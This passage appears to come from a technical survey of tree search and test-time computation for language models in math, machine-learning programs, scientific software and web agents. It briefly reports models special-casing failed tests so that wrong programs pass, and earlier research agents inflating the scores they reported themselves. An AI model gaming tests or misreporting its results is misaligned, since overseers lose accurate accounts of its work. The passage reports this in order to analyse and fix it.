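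The number of tokens a method uses can also differ from its nominal budget. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) examined two tree searches with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. The first, DPTS, is a form of MCTS that explores several branches in parallel. The second, SSDP, builds on DPTS and merges steps whose meanings appear similar. The table shows how often each search produced any final answer, right or wrong, with two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 models.

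| Problems and model | DPTS, 3,000 tokens | DPTS, 10,000 tokens | SSDP, 3,000 tokens | SSDP, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 3 billion parameters | 29.4% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| MATH500, 8 billion parameters | 26.0% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, 3 billion parameters | 50.0% | 69.7% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| GSM8K, 8 billion parameters | 67.4% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 93.6% |

At the smallest budget, the MCTS method ran out of tokens before finishing a single solution on about 70% of MATH500 problems, because it had divided its tokens among many unfinished branches. Ordinary sampling rarely has this problem. In Ugadiarov and colleagues' test on GSM8K, 32 complete answers took about 3,500 tokens, or about 110 each. Those answers came from a different model, but they give a rough idea of how many answers sampling can produce with 3,000 tokens.

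SSDP reached answers sooner than DPTS but then stopped improving. It used about 2,000 tokens on average whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. DPTS used around 4,000 even at the 3,000 limit, because the program checked the limit only after each batch of new steps. A comparison at "3,000 tokens" therefore gave DPTS about twice as many tokens as SSDP. Mahila and colleagues did not include best-of-N or majority voting, so their study shows how the two searches fail but not whether either is worth using.

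### One step in many wordings

SSDP stopped early because it had merged too many steps. It converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges two steps if their similarity is above 0.75. Each merge permanently discards one step's unexplored continuations. With the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the search ran out of steps to explore on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems. Mahila and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent different ideas in more similar ways, so the same threshold removes more alternatives.

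Still, SSDP tries to solve a real problem. Aristotle can safely merge equivalent proof steps because Lean shows which goals remain, but there is no such test for steps written in ordinary text.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, argue that these duplicates distort the exploration bonus. In one of their search trees, branch A had eight visits and branches B and C had one each. B repeated A's derivation in different words, while C used another identity. The UCT rule gave B and C the same exploration bonus, although the search had already visited B's derivation eight times through A.

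They also prove how much this can increase regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time, in a simplified setting. If every inferior approach comes in m equivalent wordings with separate counts, the regret in a long search is m times as large as with shared counts. The proof assumes that the program knows which wordings are equivalent, which is the hard part in practice.

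Their method, LPC-MCTS, uses the language model's internal representation of a text to estimate approximately how often it has occurred. Each time a representation occurs, the program pairs it with a new random list of +1s and −1s, and a small added network learns to predict the list from the representation. If the representation has occurred only once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average square of its predictions is 1. After four occurrences, the best prediction is the average of four random lists, and its average square is about 1/4. After n occurrences, the average square is about 1/n, so its inverse estimates the count. Similar texts have similar representations, so training on one wording should also raise the estimated count for another.

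In one combinatorics problem, the learned counts were 10.6 and 10.9 for two branches that repeated nearly the same construction, and 5.4 for a branch with a new approach. With the exploration constant of 2 that Zhang and colleagues used, the bonus is about 1.1 for each of the similar branches and 1.6 for the new one. Unlike SSDP, this method keeps every branch, so the search can still return to one later if the count is wrong.

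Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five mathematics competitions, with models that could run code. The table shows the average score when the same trained model used different methods to answer.

| Method of answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 24.3% | 54.0% |
| MCTS with ordinary counts | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| MCTS with learned counts | 32.8% | 66.5% |

The learned counts improved MCTS by 3.8 and 2.7 points, but by only about half a point on questions that required searching an encyclopedia. Zhang and colleagues found fewer distinct branches in the search trees for those questions, which left less duplication for the method to remove.

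The gains are more certain than the explanation for them. The counting network stops learning once training ends, so its counts don't respond to visits in the current search. When the model is answering a new question, eight visits to branch A don't lower the bonus of branch B. The learned count then measures how familiar an idea was in training. Even while the network was learning, equivalent branches shared visits only weakly. In a separate test, 16 updates on one branch raised the count of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5% on average and lowered the count of different ones by 3.2%. With full sharing, those 16 updates would have raised an equivalent branch's count from 10 to 26.

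The comparison with direct sampling also needs care, because the scores are the percentage of correct answers among 16 attempts. The search had no PRM and instead rewarded each finished solution for agreeing with the current majority answer, so it produced more solutions with that answer. Majority voting over direct samples would benefit from the same agreement without a tree. If 60% of the direct samples for a problem are correct and the errors are scattered, its score is 60%, but a vote would return the right answer almost every time. When the majority is wrong, steering toward it lowers the score. Before reinforcement learning, MCTS lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 30.5% to 27.4%, although unfinished attempts, which count as wrong, may also have contributed.

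The learned counts reduced the number of tokens generated during search by 22% for Qwen3-4B and 42% for Qwen2.5-7B on 60 AIME problems, but the time per attempt hardly changed. The search with Qwen3-4B still generated about a million tokens per problem, enough for 58 complete answers of 18,000 tokens each, the longest response allowed in training. Zhang and colleagues did not test a majority vote over that many samples.

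## Programs scored by tests: solutions that pass and do not generalise

A computer can run a program written by a language model and measure the result, so a search can use whole programs as its nodes. In each action, the model reads an existing program along with its score or error messages and writes an edited version, which the evaluator runs. Unlike a learned scorer, the evaluator measures what a program does, but only on the inputs it tests, and people usually want a program that works on other inputs.

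### Tests that accept wrong programs

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that recognises leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 1900.

The simplest way to use tests is to sample programs until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that this looked promising because researchers had found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose predictably with the number of samples, over several orders of magnitude. With a perfect verifier, every problem with a correct sample would be solved. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one, are imperfect verifiers because some wrong programs pass.

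If a fraction p of attempts are right, and the tests pass every right program and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are right is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 20% of attempts are right and the tests pass 10% of wrong programs. Out of 100 attempts, the tests accept 20 right programs and 8 wrong ones, so 71% of accepted programs are right. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. If sampling stops at the first program that passes, the success rate is 58% with up to five attempts and 71% with up to twenty. More attempts can't raise it above 71%, because some program nearly always passes by then and 29% of accepted programs are wrong.

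On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts are right, only 9% of the programs that pass the same tests are right. After 50 attempts, the developer almost always has a program that passes, but it is usually wrong. To raise the share of right programs to 91%, the tests would have to pass only 0.1% of wrong programs instead of 10%. Harder problems therefore need stricter tests, because drawing more samples does not raise the share of passing programs that are right.

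A search that edits programs can make this worse. In independent sampling, a wrong program passes by accident, but a model that sees which test failed can add a special case for that input and leave the underlying mistake in place. The fraction of wrong programs that pass may then rise as the search goes on.

### Three searches over machine-learning programs

Many programs receive a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared search methods on MLE-bench lite, a set of 22 past competitions from Kaggle. On this website, people compete to write the most accurate prediction programs. In one of the 22 competitions, the program must identify dog breeds in photographs, and in another it must detect insults in online comments.

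An agent, here a language model with a program that manages its search, gets labelled training examples and 24 hours on one GPU. It submits a program that makes predictions for a hidden test set, and it wins a medal if the program's score would have placed high enough on the competition's leaderboard.

The agent can't use the hidden answers during the search, so it relies on a validation score. It divides the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has served once as the test, then averages the five results.

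All the searches use the same kinds of edit, which Toledo and colleagues call operators:

- Draft writes a first program from the description of the task.
- Debug repairs a program that has crashed.
- Improve changes a working program to raise its score.
- Crossover combines parts of two programs, and only the evolutionary search uses it.
- Memory chooses which earlier attempts to describe in the prompt.

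AIDE, the best earlier agent on the benchmark, uses greedy search. It writes a few drafts and then keeps improving whichever program has the highest validation score.

MCTS uses the UCT rule to reach a program it has not yet edited. It creates several edited versions, debugs any that crash, and passes their validation scores back up the tree.

Evolutionary search keeps a fixed-size population of programs. It chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores, so programs scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would be chosen 45%, 30% and 25% of the time. It then improves one parent or crosses two, and the offspring replace the programs with the lowest scores. All three searches submit the program with the highest validation score.

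### Better edits mattered more than the search method

When Toledo and colleagues first ran the searches with AIDE's original operators, MCTS and evolutionary search did no better than greedy search. Raising the exploration constant in MCTS from 0 to 0.25 or 0.75 made only a marginal difference, so the search gained almost nothing by visiting a wider range of programs.

They then rewrote the operators. The new prompts call for simple changes to a program with few earlier edits and more ambitious changes once the search has edited it several times. When the model tries to improve a program, its prompt describes only the other edits of that same program, which encourages it to try something different. When it repairs a bug, the prompt lists all previous repairs so that it doesn't keep undoing and redoing the same change. The prompts also include an instruction to reason before answering, and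 the new operators generated about twice as much text as the old ones.

The table separates three changes. The first row uses OpenAI's o1-preview, and the others use DeepSeek-R1.

| Change | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Better infrastructure, with AIDE's operators and greedy search | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| New operators, with greedy search | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| MCTS instead of greedy search, with the new operators | 45.5% | 47% |

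The environment in which the programs ran made the largest difference, and the search method made the smallest. MCTS didn't lead on every measure. It won more gold medals than greedy search with OpenAI's o3 but fewer with DeepSeek-R1. A later run of the greedy agent used o3 with more reasoning effort and further improvements to the infrastructure, and reached 55%.

These averages combine very different results across competitions. The later greedy agent won a medal in all 20 attempts at detecting insults and in none of its 20 attempts at identifying dog breeds. The competitions date from 2012 to 2022, so the models' training data may also include material about some of them, as Toledo and colleagues acknowledge.

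The small effect of MCTS is consistent with the earlier Game of 24 finding that a good judge only partly makes up for poor proposals. If the model keeps suggesting similar edits, a better rule for choosing which program to edit makes little difference. In its account of the study, *ScienceFlow* (2026) also identifies the operators as a key bottleneck.

*FML-bench* (2026), a later benchmark, compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found that a simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better when many different edits could improve a program, while tree and evolutionary searches did better when improvements were rare. An agent that searched greedily until it stopped improving, then explored more widely, beat all six.

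The relation between variety and success is less clear. An earlier version with only eight tasks, *FML-bench* (2025), found that agents that explored a greater variety of solutions performed better. The larger 2026 study found no significant association between variety and the final result.

### Better programs that the search did not submit

In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, validation scores kept rising during the 24 hours, but AIDE's medal rate on the hidden test sets levelled off and even fell slightly. The search was finding programs that scored better on validation without generalising better.

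To measure the loss, Toledo and colleagues let the search run on validation scores as usual, then chose the final program by its hidden test score. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, which is several times the gain from replacing greedy search with MCTS. The searches had often produced a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one.

Letting the search use test scores throughout added 9.4 points over ordinary runs for MCTS, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 for greedy search with the new operators. Using test scores to choose only the final program recovered the whole gain for MCTS and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for greedy search. Greedy search may suffer more because it keeps building on one program, so a misleading score affects every later edit.

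These gains somewhat overstate what an agent could achieve with a better selection method, because the optimiser's curse also applies to a program chosen by its test score.

Submitting several programs is a partial remedy. When Toledo and colleagues took the three programs with the highest validation scores and counted the best test result among them, performance improved by about 10%. Validation scores are therefore useful for making a shortlist, even when they don't identify the best program on it. But a developer still needs fresh data to choose one of the three.

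Longer searches didn't solve the problem. In 90-hour runs, MCTS and greedy search with the new operators improved at a similar rate for about 50 hours, after which the medal rate of MCTS began to fall. Greedy search reached a medal rate of about 53% before it declined too. Validation scores kept rising in both cases.

### Overfitting or noisy measurement

A gap between validation and test scores can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The search may overfit by adapting its programs to accidental features of the validation data. Or the scores may be unreliable, so the search picks programs that scored well by luck. If a program with a true accuracy of 80% is tested on 1,000 random examples, its score will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. When each program is scored on a different random sample, a worse program can easily outscore a better one.

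*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, identified several sources of unreliable scores in earlier agents. The agents measured and reported their own results, which let them inflate their scores. Bugs could also raise a score, and the software that read it from a program's output sometimes misread it. Random splits of the data added noise.

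Their new agent uses a stricter procedure. Before the search begins, the system makes one split of the labelled data and uses it for every program. The agent trains on 80% of the examples. A separate process scores each program on another 10%, and the agent sees the score but not the answers. The remaining 10% is kept out of the search and used only to choose which program to submit.

On 30 competitions, the new agent reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours. The strongest earlier agent reached 72.7%. The new agent improved to 83.1% after 72 hours, whereas the earlier agents had declined with longer searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, had caused most of what earlier work called overfitting.

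If they are right, the earlier result is a weaker argument against long searches than it seemed, since better measurement can fix much of the problem. Noisy scores also weaken the comparison between search methods. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that noise could partly explain why MCTS showed no significant advantage over greedy search, because choosing carefully between candidates helps little when their scores are unreliable.

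Changes other than the evaluation also contributed to the higher ranking. The new agent used eight graphics processors at once and newer models from Google's Gemini family. It also replaced the fixed operators with ReAct agents, which can run code, read the errors and try again within a single edit. Because it uses evolutionary search, its results are not evidence for or against MCTS. The search was also short, since some programs take hours to train and it ran for only 72 hours. A longer search that compared many thousands of programs on the same 10% of the data could still overfit to it.

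### Scientific software with held-out checks

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), a system that uses tree search to write scientific software. A Gemini model rewrites a program to raise its score on a scientific task. The prompt can include a summary of a published method, or of two methods to combine. The Google researchers who built ERA checked the results on data that the search had not used.

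Instead of working down from the root as AlphaZero does, ERA chooses directly among all the programs written so far, because the model can always produce another edit of any of them. It picks the program with the highest value of

rank score + c × (1 / number of programs) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

The rank score depends only on a program's place in the ranking, so the same rule works for tasks scored on different scales. Each new program counts as one visit to itself and to each of its ancestors. Aygün and colleagues set c to 1.

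Suppose a tree has 100 programs and 600 visits in total, and rank scores run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. A new program with one visit gets a bonus of 0.01 × 24.5 / 2, or about 0.12. A program with nine visits gets about 0.02. The model can therefore edit the new program next even if it ranks nine places lower. If a line of edits stops producing improvements, its bonuses shrink and the search returns to an older program.

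One task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. Differences in equipment and procedure can hide the biological differences researchers want to study, and nearly 300 published tools are meant to remove these technical effects. ERA searched on one dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then tested the selected programs on six others, with more than 1.7 million cells. The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. It applied an existing correction, ComBat, before a second method, BBKNN, and manual tests confirmed that this combination was important.

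ERA produced programs from 87 different ideas in this experiment, and 40 of them beat every published method on the leaderboard. Picking the best of 87 by score on the test data favours programs that scored well by luck, so the 14% figure may be a little too high. But luck can't easily explain why nearly half of the programs beat the previous best.

The other main task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. For each forecasting period, ERA selected a program using the six weeks before it, then predicted the weeks that followed. Its average error score over the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, which combines forecasts from many expert teams. Selecting programs on earlier weeks guards against choosing them by their results on the weeks they have to predict. But Aygün and colleagues ran the study retrospectively, whereas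 the teams in the ensemble submitted their forecasts each week before the outcomes were known.

They also compared ERA with best-of-1,000, using searches of only 128 programs. The forecasting task in this comparison was for flu.

| Model | Gene data, best-of-1,000 | Gene data, ERA | Flu error, best-of-1,000 | Flu error, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
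| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Results typically varied between runs by about 0.01 on the gene data and about 1 on the flu forecasts, so both of Claude's differences and GPT-5's on the gene data are too small to mean much. The other differences favour ERA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gain on flu shows that a stronger model can still benefit. But these are validation scores, which the search was trying to improve, so the comparison shows only that ERA was better at raising them. The evidence that such programs also work on new data comes from the held-out tests described above.

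### Searching and training on a single problem

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the best-known evolutionary search over programs. It stores past attempts, uses hand-designed rules to choose which of them to show a language model, and asks the model for a better program. The model doesn't change during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which also reuses earlier solutions but trains the model on its own attempts at the problem.

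The search selects the starting point for each attempt. Starting from an earlier solution lets the model build on work that would not fit in one attempt. The selection rule resembles PUCT, with a bonus for highly ranked solutions with few visits. Its main term, Q, is the highest reward that any edit of a solution has reached, rather than the average.

After each batch of 512 attempts, training makes the text of the best attempts more probable, which changes the edits the model is likely to propose. An attempt with reward R gets a weight of e^(β × R), divided by the average of that value over all attempts from the same starting point. Suppose 63 attempts have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 1.1. If β is 50, the best attempt has a weight of about 45 and each of the others has a weight of about 0.3. Training therefore concentrates on the one improvement, even though it barely raises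 the average reward. The system adjusts β during training because a high value makes the early stages unstable.

One test was a problem that Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, so that when each number in B is subtracted from each number in A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences, so none occurs more than once. With {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the difference −2 occurs twice. For large n, the smallest achievable count for the most common difference is a constant times n. Mathematicians don't know the constant, but any good construction gives an upper limit for it.

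The table shows this result and the results for two related problems, called autocorrelation inequalities. OpenEvolve is an open version of AlphaEvolve. The methods in the last three rows use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a budget of 25,600 attempts.

| Method | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
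| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, best version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Best-of-25,600 | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover set new records on two of the problems, and a run cost about $500. On the Erdős problem, taking the best of 25,600 samples, without search or training, also beat AlphaEvolve, so part of the progress came from a newer model and a large number of attempts.

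OpenEvolve, which searches without training, beat best-of-25,600 on the two inequalities but not on the Erdős problem. TTT-Discover beat both methods on all three problems. This suggests that reusing solutions helps on some problems and that training adds to it, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because OpenEvolve uses a different selection rule and its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room before the model had finished.

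### When one extreme solution is enough

The Erdős construction is a list of 600 numbers that describes how densely group A fills each part of the range. Anyone can check it by confirming that the numbers meet a few conditions and calculating the limit they give. The result doesn't depend on how the program that found the list would perform on another problem. The search needs only one success, so the other 25,599 attempts can fail without harm. Keeping the highest-scoring attempt is safe here because the score directly measures the construction's quality, much as generating thousands of failed proofs is safe when an exact checker rejects them.

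This is also why TTT-Discover can use the highest reward as Q. The MCTS of Toledo and colleagues passes back averages, which hinder a search when one edit is excellent and the rest are poor, but protect it against a single lucky score. Wei and colleagues list passing back the maximum as the usual choice when tests are used to score code. If the tests are weak, a single wrong program that passes them can then attract much of the remaining search.

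A forecasting program has to work on weeks that haven't happened yet, and a Kaggle program on examples that the agent has never seen. The highest score on the search data is only an estimate of how well such a program will do on new data. The developer needs a fixed way of scoring, a separate set of examples for the final choice, and a third set to measure the chosen program's performance. If the developer uses the third set to choose between programs, it no longer gives an unbiased measurement.

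Fast code for graphics processors falls between these cases. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TTT-Discover to speed up an operation from the protein-structure program AlphaFold. On the H100 processor, its best program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition and 5,390 for best-of-25,600 sampling. The search had timed programs only on the H100, but the result was also the fastest on three other processors, including the A100, where it took less than half as long as the best human entry. The program's accuracy is less certain, because it saves time partly by storing intermediate numbers with less precision. The competition's organisers confirmed that this was within the permitted error, but warned that it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use.

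## Web agents: lookahead when actions cannot be undone

A search over programs can safely discard thousands of failed attempts because each one runs in isolation. A web agent, which is a language model that clicks, types and scrolls in a browser to carry out a user's request, can rarely test its actions this way. AlphaZero tried moves on a copy of the board, so its search didn't affect the real game. An agent has no copy of an online shop, so if it presses "Place order" to see what happens, it places a real order.

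The agent can explore the real site and try to backtrack, which risks side effects, or it can use a model to predict what each action would do.

### Tree search on a working website

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search by exploration on two benchmarks that run their own copies of popular websites. WebArena has 812 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require understanding images. One task was to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a shop's comparison list. Humans complete 78% of the tasks in WebArena and 89% in VisualWebArena.

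The search is best-first, and each round has four steps:

1. The program takes the highest-ranked page from its list of pages to explore.
2. A language model judges from screenshots whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). The program averages 20 such judgements.
3. The model suggests a next action 20 times, and the program keeps the five most frequent suggestions.
4. The program adds the pages these actions lead to to its list, ranked for now by the score of the page they came from.

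The search stops when a page scores above a threshold or after 20 pages, and the agent goes to the best page found. To switch branches, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that lead to the other page, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and typed text.

| Model | Benchmark | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% |
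| GPT-4o | WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | VisualWebArena | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | WebArena | 7.6% | 10.1% |

Every agent in the table could take at most five actions. GPT-4o without search had scored only 19.8% on VisualWebArena even when allowed up to 30 actions, so the gain can't be due to longer attempts.

Koh and colleagues varied the size of the tree on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks.

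| Depth | Actions tried per page | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% |

Looking one action ahead with five candidates added 7.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the largest tree. Searching deeper helped less, though with 200 tasks a difference of one or two points could be chance.

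The judge also limited the results. The success rate was 37.0% when the search averaged 20 judgements per page, but fell to 28.5% with a single judgement. Replacing the judge with the benchmark's own exact check raised the rate from 37.0% to 43.5%. Even with this perfect test, more than half of the tasks remained unsolved, probably because the model did not propose the right actions or the task needed more than five actions.

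The gain over best-of-N was smaller. When the agent made several complete attempts and the same judge picked one, success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. A tree search limited to five pages used about as much computation as five attempts and reached 32.0%. The full search did better but could need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search.

### Actions that a reset cannot reverse

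Resetting works on a benchmark because the researchers control the server. On a real shopping site, reloading the page doesn't cancel an order, and replaying the path to a later page could place a second one. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to block such actions. But some tasks, such as buying a kettle, require an irreversible action, which the agent should take only after it has explored the alternatives.

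*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree search designed to handle actions that cannot be undone. It separates temporary changes, such as an open menu, from persistent ones, such as a deleted post. Before acting, it flags most button clicks and any use of the Enter key as potentially destructive, with exceptions for buttons with labels such as "search". It tends to explore safe actions first.

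After acting, the program inspects the browser's network traffic. A GET request normally only retrieves information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server. If the action was destructive, the program discards all earlier pages and makes the current page the new root of the tree, because the search can't return to a state that no longer exists.

About 37% of the flagged actions were destructive, so the advance warning is cautious but most of its flags are false alarms. The network check is more reliable, but it comes too late to prevent the change.

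WebOperator also makes backtracking safer. In a separate browser tab, it jumps to the nearest page with a stable URL and repeats only the remaining actions. If a page no longer matches its stored version, WebOperator abandons the attempt. This protects the agent's current page, but both tabs use the same server, so repeating an action that WebOperator had failed to recognize as destructive would still have real effects.

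These details decided whether search helped. On 155 WebArena tasks, an agent that considered several actions at each step, without backtracking, solved 54.8%. Adding a plain tree search lowered this to 51.6%, and the complete system reached 60.0%. Most of the gain over plain tree search came from a better rule for choosing the next action, based on safety and progress as well as the score. Handling destructive actions did not itself raise the success rate. Its main benefit is avoiding unwanted changes, which the success rate only partly measures.

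The complete system solved 54.6% of all WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search. Much of this progress had little to do with search. ScribeAgent had already reached 53.0% without tree search. WebPilot, which uses MCTS, had reached 37.2%, close to the 35.8% of Branch-and-Browse, which uses best-first search.

### Searching in imagination

An agent that predicts the results of its actions can explore without acting on the website. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, in which one language model both proposes actions and serves as a world model, predicting what each action leads to. MCTS searches the predicted states using the UCT rule.

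One test was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. After a move such as "pick up the orange block", the model describes what has changed, and the program updates the state. The reward combines the probability the model gave the move with the number of goal conditions the predicted state meets. The table shows success rates for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using ten rounds of search. The worked examples given to the model did not reveal the plan's length.

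| Shortest possible plan | Chain of thought | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 22% | 67% |
| 4 moves | 14% | 76% |
| 6 moves | 2% | 74% |
| 8 moves | 2% | 48% |
| 10 moves | 0% | 17% |
| 12 moves | 0% | 9% |

Searching over predicted outcomes greatly extended what the model could plan, but success fell sharply beyond six moves. Prediction errors are one possible cause, and ten rounds of search also cover a smaller share of a deeper tree. Blocksworld is also much simpler than the web, because a program can list the legal moves and compare the blocks with the goal.

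*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to websites with a system called WebDreamer. GPT-4o proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. It then describes in a sentence or two how each remaining action would change the page, and scores the predicted outcomes. The agent carries out the best-scoring action, reads the real page and starts again.

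The table compares WebDreamer with Koh and colleagues' tree search and with a reactive agent, which acts without lookahead. All three used GPT-4o on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. Each range spans the averages for three websites.

| Measure | Reactive | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Actions per task | 3.4–5.1 | 9.9–13.6 | 4.1–5.2 |
| Seconds per task | 68–88 | 749–972 | 179–234 |

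Tree search solved about six more tasks than WebDreamer, a difference that could easily be chance. It also took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with three or four for WebDreamer. Having GPT-4o score the proposed actions without predicting their results gave only a small gain over the reactive agent, so the simulation did contribute.

WebDreamer could also run on real websites, where Gu and colleagues found tree search infeasible because they couldn't reset the sites. It raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from one benchmark and from 20.2% to 25.0% on the 104 tasks of another.

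Simulating actions gives the agent fewer chances to cause harm while exploring, but it doesn't make the chosen action safe. If the model predicts that a button will show an order summary and the button instead places the order, the agent learns of the mistake only after placing it.

### How prediction errors add up

If each predicted step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step forecast is entirely right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Raising accuracy to 99% per step would bring this to about 95%. In chess, MAV tracked the board almost perfectly, which let it search without rules supplied from outside.

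A model's errors in predicting web pages are unlikely to be independent. If it wrongly predicts that a discount code will work, the prices it predicts for all later pages will be wrong too. But an agent can still rank actions correctly using a forecast that contains mistakes.

Gu and colleagues tested forecasts of one, two and three steps, and one step worked best. In longer forecasts, GPT-4o tended to predict that the page would contain whatever button the next step required. Every path then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

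Replanning after each real action limits the damage from wrong forecasts. An agent that takes five actions with one-step forecasts still relies on five predictions, and all five are correct only 59% of the time. But it sees the real page after each action, so an error in one forecast doesn't carry over into the next. If the action can be undone, the agent can go back and try something else.

Replanning can't undo a placed order or a sent message. It also doesn't make a long forecast more accurate, so it helps little when the value of an action becomes clear only several steps later. More search with the same simulator doesn't correct the simulator's consistent errors, and may favour the branches with the most optimistic predictions.

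### Better simulators and modest gains

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) later trained simulators specifically for the web, using more than a million recorded browsing sessions. A GPT-4o judge gave the largest model about 71 out of 100 for correctly predicting the effects of actions, level with Claude Opus 4.1 and well above GPT-4o's own score of about 60.

Lookahead with these simulators helped only slightly. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple web tasks, an agent scored 64.3% without lookahead and 65.5% when it used WebWorld to predict results and GPT-4o to compare them. Using MCTS instead of simply choosing the best prediction gave 65.4%. Replacing the GPT-4o judge with GPT-5 gave 67.5%, the largest gain. Since GPT-4o's score on this benchmark has a standard error of about two points, most of these differences are too small to be reliable. Xiao and colleagues also found that WebWorld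 tends to predict overly favourable outcomes, a particularly harmful bias in a simulator that guides a search.

The simulator was more useful for producing training data. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena after training on 8,000 sessions generated with WebWorld. The trained agent acts without lookahead, so it doesn't need to run the simulator for every task.

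Even a perfect simulator may not help an agent that uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents in four games and robot tasks an exact copy of their environment, where they could try an action before taking it for real. Most models did worse on average with this option, and the GPT-5 family was the only exception. Some agents hardly ever used the simulator, and others misread its results. A tree search avoids the first problem because a program decides when to simulate, but it still depends on a model to judge the outcomes.

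### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to explore and recover from mistakes without a separate search program. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this theoretically for a tree that the agent can discover only by acting in it. The training includes no instructions about when to branch or turn back.

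Tree search can also be used in training. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares GRPO, a method that learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, with a version that arranges the attempts in a tree. On a set of general assistant tasks, GRPO raised a Qwen2.5 model's score from 4.2 to 14.7, and the tree version raised it to 16.8. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts online, GRPO raised the score from 1.3 to 2.3, and the tree version raised it to 2.7. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. These agents mainly look up information, so they seldom face irreversible actions.

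Neither result shows whether lookahead still helps such an agent after training. A direct test would run the same trained agent with and without lookahead, on the same websites and with equal computation. The gain may well be smaller than for GPT-4o in 2024, because a trained agent should make fewer of the mistakes that search corrects.

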